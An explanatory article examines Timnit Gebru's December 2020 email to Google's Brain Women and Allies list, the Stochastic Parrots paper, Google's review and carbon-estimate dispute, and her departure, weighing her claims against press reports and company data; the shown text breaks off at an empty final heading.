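# Timnit Gebru's December 2020 email to Google Brain Women and Allies

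## Gebru, the Ethical AI team and the paper Google reviewed

On 1 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, sent an email to the internal mailing list Brain Women and Allies. She told colleagues that their work on diversity was futile, and that managers had ordered her, without a proper explanation, to retract a research paper. Google ended her employment the next day and gave the email as one of its reasons. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the full email and a message to staff from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division.

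Gebru was writing to people who knew the managers and the history of the list, so she explained neither.

### Gebru's work before Google

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family and came to the United States as a teenage refugee. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford, designed audio circuits at Apple, and then took a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Simonite (2021) describes her thesis project in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, an investigation for Wired. She and her collaborators trained software to recognise cars, ran it over Google Street View photographs of 200 American cities, and used the 22 million cars it found to estimate things like household income and voting patterns.

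By the time she finished, the work troubled her. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that a program American courts used to predict reoffending made more false predictions against Black people than against white people, though the program's maker disputed the analysis. Gebru began to wonder whether the crime data in her own project reflected biased policing. In the last chapter of her thesis, she wrote that most data-mining research, including her own, suffered from algorithmic bias.

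Her best-known study, Gender Shades, followed in February 2018. She and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were nearly perfect on white men but misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time. Gebru was then working for Microsoft, one of the companies whose product did badly, and its research lab promoted the press coverage on its homepage. A second project, Datasheets for Datasets, was based on a practice at Apple, where engineers read a standard data sheet for every component they considered using. Machine-learning engineers had nothing comparable and mostly used whatever data was easiest to get. Gebru and her co-authors proposed that machine-learning engineers document what their datasets contain, a demand that also appears in the paper Google later wanted withdrawn.

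At the field's main conference in 2016, Gebru counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees. She wrote on Facebook afterwards that she was worried not about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community." An email list she had started for Black researchers grew into Black in AI, which held its first workshop in December 2017.

That remark touches on a division between two research communities. AI ethics deals mainly with harms AI causes now, such as bias, surveillance, bad labour conditions and concentrated power. Much of it grew out of an annual workshop on fairness in machine learning that began in 2014. The workshop's founders at first had trouble convincing their peers that there was much to discuss. AI safety deals mainly with keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe. The two differ in emphasis, and some researchers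 work on both.

### The Ethical AI team and its managers

Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that writes descriptions of images, moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and formed the Ethical AI team a year later. Dean and Samy Bengio, a senior researcher at Google Brain, met Gebru at the Black in AI workshop and suggested that she join them. Women who had worked at Google Brain warned her against it. Gebru thought about turning the job down until Mitchell offered to lead the team with her, and she started in September 2018.

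The team belonged to Google Brain, then the company's most prominent AI lab, and had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists. Gebru and Mitchell reported to Bengio, the "Samy" of the email. Bengio at first reported directly to Dean, but by late 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, was between them in the reporting line. She is the unnamed "manager's manager" in Gebru's email.

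Google's other groups working on what it called responsible AI had closer ties to the business, while Ethical AI had more freedom to choose its subjects. Google's cloud division adopted the team's Model Cards, short public summaries of where an algorithm performs well and where it fails. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to public figures and to sell it only to vetted media companies.

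Other proposals met resistance. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* describes a spring 2020 plan to test whether pedestrian-detection data from Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent company as Google, worked equally well for all skin tones. The team spent months in meetings with Waymo and Google's lawyers before it could proceed. Gebru told Bloomberg that when she could not change things internally, she would sometimes publish a paper and wait for outside attention to put pressure on the company.

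### The mailing list

Brain Women and Allies was an email list for women in Google Brain and their supporters. About two months after she arrived, Gebru joined a discussion there and wrote about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior positions. The New York Times had just reported that Google gave a $90 million exit package to an executive despite a sexual harassment accusation, and thousands of employees, including Gebru, had walked out in protest. Dean and a human resources representative called her to a short meeting about her message.

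She and Mitchell soon took a longer set of complaints to Dean over lunch. They said that women got lower positions than less qualified men, that managers left women out of meetings, and that a researcher in Dean's group faced allegations of sexual harassment. People familiar with the conversation told Bloomberg that Dean disputed the claim about positions and said he would look into the harassment allegations. Afterward, Google promoted Gebru, and Dean told her that the hiring committee had not seen her whole résumé, which she found hard to believe. Dean also let Mitchell switch supervisors.

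In 2019 they and two colleagues circulated a document alleging that Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags." Gebru had therefore written such documents herself before she told the list in 2020 to stop writing them. She explained in the first lines of the email that she had stopped posting to the list after her earlier posts brought her "micro and macro aggressions" and harassment, and that someone had then begun moderating it.

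Not everyone at Google liked her manner. In the summer of 2020, a colleague on a different list, for new AI papers, posted an enthusiastic note about a text-generating system that had just gone on sale. Gebru replied with a warning that such systems sometimes produce racist and sexist language. When others continued the thread without mentioning her reply, she criticised them for it, and a heated argument about racism and sexism at work followed. One Google researcher told Simonite anonymously that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and could make people avoid certain technical topics around her. Gebru agreed that the exchange became heated but thought it was productive.

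### Large language models in 2020

The AI systems in that argument were large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training, a model repeatedly predicts a missing or following word and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, explained in Fortune that this training also enables the model to answer questions about a passage or summarise a document, tasks that had each needed specially trained software before.

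Two language models dominated the discussion. The larger version of Google's BERT, released in 2018, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 3.3 billion words. In October 2019 Dean and two search executives presented BERT to journalists as technology that would help Google Search understand long queries. When a reporter asked whether it might learn sexist language, Dean answered that Google checked for this and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the larger BERT, and was trained on almost half a trillion words. It could write passable sonnets, jokes and computer code.

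Google had money at stake in at least two ways. Search, which used BERT, brought in $26.3 billion in one quarter of 2020, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*, though nobody has published how much BERT added to that. Google also rented out computing power. Kahn points out that BERT ran best on Google's own processors, which outside companies could use only through its cloud service, so Google gained whenever other firms built on BERT. The market for such models was still fairly small, but one analyst expected it to grow very quickly.

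### What the Stochastic Parrots paper argues

The paper's full title is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Google's managers objected to a draft from autumn 2020. The published version, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared in March 2021 and differs somewhat from the draft, since it covers a model from that year. The main criticisms seem unchanged, as they also appear in MIT Technology Review's December 2020 summary of the draft, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*.

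The paper first discusses energy use and financial cost. It cites a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. Much of that total came from the search, and Strubell's team estimated that a single training run of BERT used about as much energy as one flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues are equally concerned with who bears the environmental and financial burdens. They write that the Maldives will probably be under water by 2100, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language of the islands. High prices also shut out poorer researchers. By Strubell's estimate, a gain of 0.1 on a standard translation score could cost $150,000 in computing.

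Bender and colleagues then turn to the training data and explain how even a huge sample of the web fails to represent everybody. OpenAI assembled the text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering narrows the sample further. The makers of one large dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, and so probably lost many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for the problem that arises when a dataset is too big for anyone to describe afterwards. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers.

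Models absorb the prejudices in such text. The paper cites a study in which BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and another in which models like GPT-3 produced toxic sentences from harmless prompts. The authors argue that testing can't catch all of this, because testers have to know in advance which groups to check for and because the automated tools that score text for toxicity are also biased.

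The title comes from the last argument. A language model is trained only on the form of language, without access to what the words refer to, so on this view it is a stochastic (that is, random) parrot, "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability. People read intentions into any fluent text, so they may trust statements that no person vouches for. Others can exploit that trust, for example by filling extremist message boards with invented supporters. The paper also cites a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them."

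Of the four arguments, the claim about understanding has held up least well. Researchers later trained a small model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. At least in this toy case, a model trained only on form learned something about the world behind it. The warning about trust does not depend on this point, because fluent text with no accountable author can mislead readers whether or not the system that wrote it understands anything.

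Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh costs before building large models, to imagine beforehand how a project might fail, and to consider watermarks for machine-written text. They did not ask for a ban on large models, and they conceded that bigger models had improved speech recognition, which deaf people use for captions.

The paper reported no new experiments, and many of its criticisms had already been published. Kahn noted that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 had a substantial section on bias and energy use. Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw it after submission called it "middle of the road."

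### Seven authors, four names

Press reports disagree about how many people wrote the paper. Kahn and MIT Technology Review counted six. In his message to staff, Dean mentioned Gebru, "four fellow Googlers" and some outside collaborators, and Bloomberg also counted five Google authors. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) gave seven authors in total.

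Seven people wrote the paper, according to the acknowledgments in the published version. Bender (2021) listed all seven in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk that September. Emily M. Bender, a linguist, and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington. Gebru, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson were at Google when they wrote it. The early miscounts are understandable, since Bender had asked MIT Technology Review to withhold her co-authors' names for fear of repercussions.

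The title page lists only four names because, according to the acknowledgments, some authors "were required by their employer to remove their names." By elimination, these were Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson, who are thanked in the acknowledgments for their comments. Gebru had left Google by then and gave Black in AI as her affiliation. Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether." Bengio, who had managed both Gebru and Mitchell, is also thanked.

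### From first message to approval

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible-AI teams had attended, but nobody had invited theirs. The same month Gebru sent Bender a private message on Twitter asking whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models or could recommend something. KVIA's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry* quotes the message. Bender had not written anything on the subject, and the two decided to write a paper together.

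Gebru told Google's communications department about the project and mentioned it to Marian Croak, an executive on an internal panel that reviewed sensitive technology, who said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy. Dean also knew about the project. In a performance review, he had encouraged Gebru to help other teams develop language models in line with Google's AI principles. Simonite dates this review to October 2020 and Bloomberg to the spring. According to Simonite, Gebru responded by telling Dean about the draft, and he replied that the subject was outside his expertise but that he would learn from reading it. These accounts don't show that Dean or Croak had read the paper, and Croak never received her copy.

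Gebru and her co-authors hoped to present the paper at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in March 2021. Google required its researchers to clear papers through an internal publication review before sending them out. Vice reports that Gebru submitted the draft on 7 October and received approval the next day. About six weeks later, Kacholia told her to retract it.

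## What the email says, and how its claims hold up

Gebru starts the email with hiring and does not mention the order to retract her paper until the fifth paragraph. She had been contributing to a document by two colleagues, who were dismayed that after so much talk about diversity "this org seems to have hired 14% or so women this year." She writes that her own manager, Bengio, hired 39% women although he had "zero incentive" to do so. This leads to her main advice, which is to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference."

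### The hiring figures and the argument about incentives

The 14% figure is for "this org," which could mean Google Brain, whose mailing list Gebru was writing to, or the whole research division. When she repeated the figure in a December 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, the editors inserted "Google Research" as an explanation. She hedged both percentages and gave no head counts for either, and in a small group a few hires would change the result a lot.

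Google's *2021 Diversity Annual Report* contains the company's hiring data for 2020. The data do not list research separately, so they can neither confirm nor refute Gebru's figures, but they do provide a comparison.

| Group | Women among new hires, 2020 | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| "This org" | about 14% | Gebru |
| Bengio's hires | 39% | Gebru |
| Google worldwide, technical jobs | 27.9% | Google |
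| Google worldwide, all jobs | 33.7% | Google |

Technical jobs are probably the fairer comparison for a research group. If Gebru's numbers were right, her organisation hired women at about half the rate for Google's technical workforce as a whole, while Bengio's rate was much higher than the workforce's.

She attributed the gap to incentives. Google had diversity targets, but she wrote that nobody knew where they came from, that they "are never met anyways," and that leaders who missed them faced "zero accountability." She also wrote that "your life gets worse when you start advocating for underrepresented people." Other leaders became annoyed, she said, and were then reluctant to give advocates good ratings in "calibration," the process in which managers compare and settle performance scores. If she was right, another well-argued document would achieve little, because it would leave both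 incentives unchanged.

The claim about leaders is well supported, at least for the most senior ones. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had for years rejected proposals from shareholders and employees to set diversity goals and tie executives' pay to them, according to Fox Business' *Google to evaluate executives on diversity and inclusion*. Irene Knapp, an employee, argued for one such proposal at the 2018 shareholder meeting. Google did not announce until February 2021, more than two months after the email, that it would consider diversity in its vice presidents' reviews.

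The evidence that advocates suffered for their advocacy is mostly personal testimony. Simonite reports that Mitchell told Dean she had been unfairly labeled uncollaborative in performance reviews and had missed promotions and raises as a result. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that when she was about to become a manager, Bengio had to pass on a question from others about whether she knew she could get fired for things. She asked colleagues who had become managers at her level, and none had faced such questions. But Gebru did become a manager, and Google had promoted her after she complained to Dean.

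Her statement that diversity work "doesn't make a difference" is harder to defend if it applies to all of Google. Women held 16.6% of the company's technical jobs in the first figures it published, in 2014, and 24.6% in the figures for 2020. The share rose by little more than one percentage point a year, and it is impossible to tell from these figures whether employees' documents or Google's programmes contributed.

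Gebru also wanted less talk of mentoring and more of the "toxic environments" that held people back. Google publishes an index of how often employees leave, in which 100 is the average. Women worldwide scored 84 for 2020, so they left less often than men. Black women in the United States scored 146, up from 110 a year earlier. The index doesn't show why people left, and Black women were only 1.8% of Google's American staff, so a modest number of departures could change their score. Still, the figures fit her complaint much better for Black women than for women in general.

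### The order to retract the paper

Gebru then presents the paper as an example of the same problem. She writes that a recent meeting of Black researchers had ended in "an emotional show of exasperation" and was followed by "silencing in the most fundamental way possible." She tells the story in the second person, asking readers to imagine it happening to them.

In the email, Gebru says she had sent a paper to more than 30 researchers for comments. She had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing, and in two months they had only asked for updates. One day at about 2 pm, a meeting appeared on her calendar for 4:30, and nobody would tell her what it was about. At the meeting, her manager's manager (Kacholia) said "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by 27 November, in a week when almost everyone would be away. Gebru asked who objected, what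 the objections were and whether she could fix the text. She eventually learned that her manager was allowed to read her a "privileged and confidential" document, but that she would not be told who wrote it. She sent a detailed reply and was again told to retract the paper.

Simonite's reconstruction for Wired and the interview in MIT Technology Review agree with nearly all of this. Gebru was a main source for both, so they aren't fully independent of the email. But Simonite also refers to notes Gebru made at the time, and Google's explanation supports her account of the secrecy.

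According to Simonite, Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. He did so on Thanksgiving Day, 26 November. By Gebru's recollection and notes, the document contained no requests for specific edits. Its criticisms were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and made the technology look too bleak, and it included a claim that Google had "engineered" all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Google said that managers were not more open partly because they feared she would spread the criticism around the company. In giving that reason, Google conceded that there was some secrecy. A few days after the reading, Gebru wrote to hundreds of colleagues, mostly about the secrecy itself, although her doing so may seem to justify the managers' fear.

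Gebru's six-page reply was titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google." She sent it on Friday, the day of the deadline, and told MIT Technology Review that her covering message had asked for "an openness for further conversation rather than just further orders." Kacholia responded on Monday by asking Gebru to confirm that she had complied. The email's phrase "completely ignored" therefore seems fair about the contents of her reply.

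According to the interview, Gebru chose the 30 readers from people who built large language models, used them, or studied their biases, and from people likely to disagree with the paper. She and her co-authors had collected the comments in a document and still meant to work through them. This makes it harder to see the draft as careless, but it also means they didn't consider it finished.

Gebru's email and her later interview differ on a minor point, how long before her vacation the meeting took place. The email says a week. In the interview, she said the meeting was on the Thursday before Thanksgiving, one day before her vacation. That Thursday was 19 November, and Simonite reports that she left on a road trip on Saturday the 28th, so the email is probably closer.

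A more serious problem is that the email mentions retraction but omits the alternative Kacholia offered. According to Simonite, Kacholia ordered Gebru either to retract the paper or to remove her own name and those of several members of her team. Gebru herself quoted the second option to MIT Technology Review when she described Kacholia's Monday message. A colleague who read the email would have concluded that Google wanted to stop the paper altogether, when in fact the outside authors could have published it without Google's name attached. Gebru might reasonably have found this little better, since she would have lost credit for her own research and Google would still have separated itself from the findings. Even so, the list's readers needed to know about the choice to judge the order.

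Gebru asked whether the procedure was normal or "just happen[s] to people like me who are constantly dehumanized." Other Google researchers told Simonite that AI papers quite often raise internal concerns before publication, but that authors can usually work through managers' objections. Gebru had expected to do the same, because in earlier cases the public relations and policy staff had disputed particular wording and, in her view, watered down results. The unusual part was therefore the refusal to negotiate.

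It is much harder to show that race or sex explains that refusal. Google's lawyers also changed another paper on large language models, published after Gebru had left, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini complained internally of "Big Brother stepping in." This suggests that the subject alone could attract interference. But that paper did come out, whereas Gebru got no edits to consider. One comparison can't separate the effects of the topic, her history of conflict with managers, and prejudice.

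Gebru also told her readers that the order was "the opposite of the NAUWU principles which we discussed." NAUWU stands for "Nothing about us without us," a set of principles that she and her colleagues had drawn up for including under-represented people in decisions. She told MIT Technology Review that the first principle was psychological safety, which she explained as not punishing people for speaking up.

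### The legal dispute and the "impact award"

Gebru wrote that she was amazed that managers could treat her like this and then ask her for extra diversity work. As an example, she said that the year before, Google's lawyers had been ready "to throw us under the bus" until she and a colleague hired "feminist lawyers who threatened to sue Google." The next day she received "some random 'impact award.'" She called this "pure gaslighting," meaning that it made her doubt her own sense of what was happening.

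The dispute began, Simonite writes, when Gebru and another woman warned Dean about a male researcher who had previously been accused of sexual harassment. Managers did not appear to act until several people at the company accused him, and Google then fired him. His lawyers sent Google a letter accusing the two women of defamation. Google's lawyers advised the women to hire their own counsel. The women's lawyers replied that Google had a duty to represent its employees, and the women heard nothing after that.

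Google's account differs on whether it was slow to act and whether it fired the man. The company told Bloomberg that it began investigating immediately after it received reports about him, and that he left before the investigation ended.

Simonite's account is also milder than the email, because it includes a warning from the women's lawyers but no explicit threat to sue. Companies sometimes tell employees to get separate lawyers because their interests may conflict, so the advice alone doesn't prove that Google planned to abandon the women. From the women's point of view, though, they had reported a danger to their employer and then had to pay for lawyers because of it, which is a clear example of the harm to advocates that Gebru describes. Gebru is the only source for the award and its timing.

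### Outside pressure and the Congressional Black Caucus

Gebru made her only practical proposal in the last paragraph. She wrote that people who wanted change should focus on "leadership accountability" and consider "what types of pressures can also be applied from the outside." Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, the organisation of Black members of the US Congress, which she believed had "started forcing tech companies to report their diversity numbers."

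The dates do not fit, because Google published its first diversity figures on 28 May 2014 and the Congressional Black Caucus launched its campaign on the technology industry a year later, according to the Caucus' *TECH2020 5 Year Report* (2020). The report credits civil rights leader Jesse Jackson's Rainbow PUSH Coalition with helping to lead the push for data. KQED's *Congressional Black Caucus Challenges Silicon Valley Leaders on Diversity* reports that when Caucus members toured Silicon Valley in August 2015, their chair called the companies' employment reports "embarrassing."

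The earlier pressure came from journalists and from Jackson. Jacobson (2014) writes in *Google finally discloses its diversity record, and it's not good* that CNN asked leading technology companies for their diversity numbers in 2011, and 17 refused. Google had also resisted such calls. Jackson spoke at Google's annual meeting in May 2014, where, NDTV reported, executive David Drummond announced that the company would release its numbers and said of its earlier reluctance, "quite frankly, we are wrong about that." Google told Jacobson that it had been working on the release for most of a year and had invited Jackson, so the decision was not purely a response to pressure. Gebru named the wrong organisation, but the case still supports her point, because Google released long-withheld information while outsiders were demanding it.

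### Dean's reply

In his message to staff, Dean wrote that he felt bad that hundreds of people had received an email "telling you to stop work on critical DEI programs." He added, "Please don't," and said he understood the frustration about the pace of progress but there was important work ahead.

Gebru had not quite told them that. She told readers to stop only one thing, writing documents, and suggested what they should do instead. In the email as a whole, she asks people who care about diversity to change their method. Dean had some basis for his reading. Gebru's list of things that "don't matter" included the diversity targets and the talk of mentoring, which a manager would naturally count as DEI programmes, and an employee who took her at her word might well have dropped them. But his summary omitted her proposal, and without it she appears to be urging colleagues to give up.

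### What Google changed, and what it dropped

On 19 February 2021, Google announced the results of an internal review of Gebru's departure. Vice presidents and more senior executives would now be evaluated partly on diversity. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that their pay would depend partly on meeting diversity goals, while Fox Business described a new element in performance reviews and noted that Google had not explained what it would measure or how pay would change. Google's own report uses weaker wording than either, referring to "evaluation considerations" in those reviews, which it says would "drive leadership accountability."

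Simonite thought this might be a quiet concession to Gebru. Gebru agreed, writing on Twitter that Google now planned to do things she had presumably "got fired asking for, without holding anyone accountable for their actions" (quoted in The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher*, 2021). Alex Hanna, a member of her former team, had complained of "zero accountability" the day before. By accountability they meant consequences for the managers who had dealt with Gebru. Google apologised through Dean for a lack of sensitivity, but did not release the review's findings or announce any such consequences. The new rule made executives answerable for diversity results, which was the kind of accountability Gebru had asked for in the email's passage on hiring.

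Hiring results improved after the new reviews, though the cause is uncertain. Google (2022) reported that 2021 was its best year yet for hiring women worldwide and Black and Latino people in the United States, measured as a share of new hires. But Black people's share of US hires had already risen from 5.5% to 8.8% in 2020, before the new reviews. In June 2020, amid the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, chief executive Sundar Pichai had set a goal of raising the share of leaders from under-represented groups by 30% by 2025.

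Google reached that goal in 2022, according to The Verge's *Google tells employees why it's ending DEI hiring goals*. "Never met" is therefore untrue of Google's later public targets, but Gebru was complaining about earlier, internal ones. The goal was also modest in absolute terms. About 4% of Google's American leaders in 2020 were neither white nor Asian, and a 30% increase would bring a group of that size to just over 5%. Black employees' share of Google's whole American workforce rose from 3.7% to 5.7% in the company's 2024 report, and Latino employees' share rose from 5.9% to 7.5%, according to B&T.

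On 5 February 2025, Google dropped its diversity hiring goals. Fiona Cicconi, its head of human resources, told employees in a memo that "in the future we will no longer have aspirational goals." She cited court decisions and President Trump's executive orders, which applied to Google as a federal contractor. ESG Today's *Google Eliminates DEI Goals* explains that one order required contractors to affirm that they did not engage in "illegal DEI." Google also cut a line from its annual financial report that committed it to diversity "in everything we do." It would keep its groups for employees of particular backgrounds. Fiona Jackson (2025) wrote in *Google Halts Its Diversity and Inclusion Hiring Goals* that the company was also considering whether to stop publishing its annual diversity report, a disclosure that began in 2014.

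These events support Gebru's claim that Google's leaders had faced little formal accountability for diversity, and even more strongly support her view of outside pressure. Google disclosed its numbers after Jackson's campaign, set its leadership goal during the protests of 2020, and changed its executives' reviews after the public outcry over Gebru's departure. It dropped its hiring goals when the federal government applied pressure in the opposite direction. Employees' documents may have shaped some of the details, but the timing suggests that they rarely determined whether Google acted. Cicconi did not say in her memo whether diversity would still count in vice presidents' reviews, though without hiring goals Google would have less to measure those executives against.

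## Why Google rejected the paper and how Gebru's employment ended

On the evening of 2 December 2020, Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. The next morning, Dean gave the company's account in an email to the research division. He wrote that the paper had come too late for the required review, that it "ignored too much relevant research," and that Gebru had resigned. Her team and many researchers outside Google rejected this account.

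### The two-week rule

Dean wrote that Google requires two weeks for this kind of review and that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline. Gebru entered the paper in the review system on 7 October, and it was approved shortly after midnight. Nobody disputes these dates, but people disagree about whether anyone at Google followed the two-week rule.

Her team replied on 7 December with a public letter denying that two weeks' notice was a "hard requirement," according to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru’s team at Google is going public with their side* (2020). In internal data the team had collected, most papers were approved right before the deadline, and 41% were approved after it. The Verge reviewed the analysis for *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apologizes for Timnit Gebru controversy but not her* (2020), but the article gives neither the number of papers nor the period covered.

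These figures count approvals, so they don't directly show how much notice authors gave. A paper approved the day before a deadline might have been with reviewers for two weeks. The 41% is harder for Dean to explain. Conferences rarely take late papers, so many of those authors had presumably submitted first and got clearance afterwards, which is a looser practice than Gebru's. The team also wrote that Google applied the policy "unevenly and discriminatorily." The data support "unevenly" much better than "discriminatorily," because the reported figures don't compare how Google treated different groups of authors.

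According to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), the team also wrote that Bengio and a subject expert had approved the paper in September, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it before it entered the review system. Gebru and Bender began working together only that month, so Bengio and the expert probably approved a plan or an early draft.

Even if the authors did break the rule, that explains little of what followed. A notice period gives reviewers time to read, and they had had about six weeks by the time Kacholia ordered the retraction. The team wrote that the deadline for the final version was still more than a month away, yet the authors got no written feedback and no chance to revise. Dean told staff that the authors "were given feedback about why" the paper fell short. He could say this because Bengio had read the criticisms aloud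 to Gebru, but she had no written copy to work from.

### The carbon figure

Dean gave two examples of missing research. He said the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies," and raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. He named no studies. Simonite reports that the energy complaint concerned one of the paper's eight sections, and that Dean repeated it so often that colleagues joked about carving "I have an objection to Parrots section three" on his tombstone.

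Dean later co-wrote a study that lets readers check the energy complaint in detail. It examined an estimate that Bender, Gebru and colleagues had cited, of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one model and the automated search for its design. In such a search, a program trains many variants of a model and keeps the designs that perform best. Google researchers had used this kind of search to find the Evolved Transformer, a design for translation and other language tasks.

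Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, had to estimate the search's emissions from published information. The search had run for 979 million training steps. A large standard model took 84 hours to run 300,000 steps on a machine with eight graphics processors, so at that rate the search would have taken 274,120 hours. They multiplied this by the machine's power draw, about 1,515 watts, and added 58% for cooling and other overheads. They then applied the average emissions rate of American electricity, which gave 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

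Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, had Google's own measurements.

| | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 8 graphics processors | 200 Google TPU v2 chips |
| Running time | 274,120 hours | 6.8 days |
| Overhead for cooling etc. | 58% | 10% |
| Energy | 656 MWh | 7.5 MWh |
| Emissions per kWh | 0.43 kg | 0.43 kg |
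| Total emissions | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

Dividing 284 by 3.2 gives roughly 89; Patterson and colleagues give 88, presumably because they used unrounded numbers. The largest part of the gap arose because Google's researchers had tested the variants on a small "proxy" task and scaled up only the best designs, while Strubell and colleagues mistakenly assumed full-size training throughout. That made their estimate 18.7 times too high even for an organisation with average equipment. Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for the remaining factor of a little under five. Cleaner electricity contributed almost nothing, since both calculations use nearly the same emissions per kilowatt-hour.

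Dean was therefore right that the number was far too high. But his study appeared in April 2021, a month after the Stochastic Parrots paper was published and about six months after the authors submitted their draft, so they could not have cited it. Patterson and colleagues were forgiving about the error, writing that the use of small proxies "may not be obvious" to outsiders. Their first recommendation was that researchers measure and publish their own energy use so that others don't have to guess.

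Some relevant work existed in late 2020. A paper in Science that year found that data centres worldwide used only 6% more energy than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Google had also described GShard, a translation system that needs much less computation because it activates only a small fraction of its parameters for each piece of text. If the draft ignored such research, Dean's criticism was fair.

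The authors could easily have dealt with this criticism by correcting a paragraph, however. Google's own records had the facts needed to correct the 284-tonne figure, and an internal reviewer who knew about the proxy task could have supplied them in a few lines. One could answer that five of the authors worked at Google and might have asked the people who ran the search.

The correction also did not resolve the broader concern about large models. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the figure they had just debunked. They compared this with about three round trips of a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York, and noted that four large Google models together had used less than 0.005% of the energy the company consumed in 2019. GShard's emissions were only 4.3 tonnes. A large model's emissions therefore depended heavily on how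 its makers built it, as Dean had argued, but those of GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020, were high. All these numbers leave out the energy a model uses to answer queries, which by industry estimates accounts for 80–90% of the computing. Dean and his co-authors wrote that Bender, Gebru and colleagues "raise several legitimate issues."

### Bias research, and the decision to reject

Dean's complaint about bias is harder to test because it was less specific. Google researchers had published on the subject. Patterson and colleagues, for example, cite company work from 2018 and 2020 on reducing gender bias in translation. A survey of the dangers ought to mention attempts to reduce them, but a list of partial remedies would not have answered the paper's argument about the limits of testing.

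Simonite found that Dean's reasoning made little sense to many AI researchers, who knew that complaints about citations usually lead to a revision. Reviewers for the conference then accepted the paper, which makes it difficult to argue that its flaws were beyond repair. Their decision doesn't prove that the paper covered the literature well, and Google could set a higher standard for work that carried its name.

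Other explanations for the rejection rely on weaker evidence. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads." Some people suspected that other responsible-AI groups resented Gebru's team for working on language models. Mitchell had argued to executives that publishing the paper would show Google could police itself. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia "ultimately made" the decision, but he did not say who had raised the objections, and Simonite could not find out.

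### The conditions message and Kacholia's reply

On Tuesday 1 December, Gebru sent the email to Brain Women and Allies and a more conciliatory one, the conditions message, to Kacholia. In Simonite's account, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team would not be too destabilised.

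In writing to staff, Dean described Gebru's message as a set of demands. He wrote that she wanted the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and their exact feedback, and that without this "she would leave Google and work on an end date." He left out her offer to remove her name from the paper, one of the two things Kacholia had asked for. The two accounts are otherwise similar, and both describe her departure as conditional without giving a date.

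Kacholia answered the next day. "We cannot agree as you are requesting," she wrote, and added that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects." Her stated reason was that parts of the email to the list showed "behavior inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager." Gebru was in Austin, on her road trip, when one of her staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned. She then found Kacholia's reply in her personal inbox. Platformer wrote in its introduction to the email that Google fired her "a few days later," but only one day had passed.

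Google decided to reject the paper before Gebru wrote the email, so the email played no part in that decision. Kacholia didn't give it as her reason for refusing the conditions either. She used it to justify ending the job immediately instead of later. Simonite's quotations don't show which parts of the email Kacholia objected to. Dean's message to staff points to the advice about diversity work, but Gebru had also described a confidential review to hundreds of colleagues.

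### Resignation or dismissal

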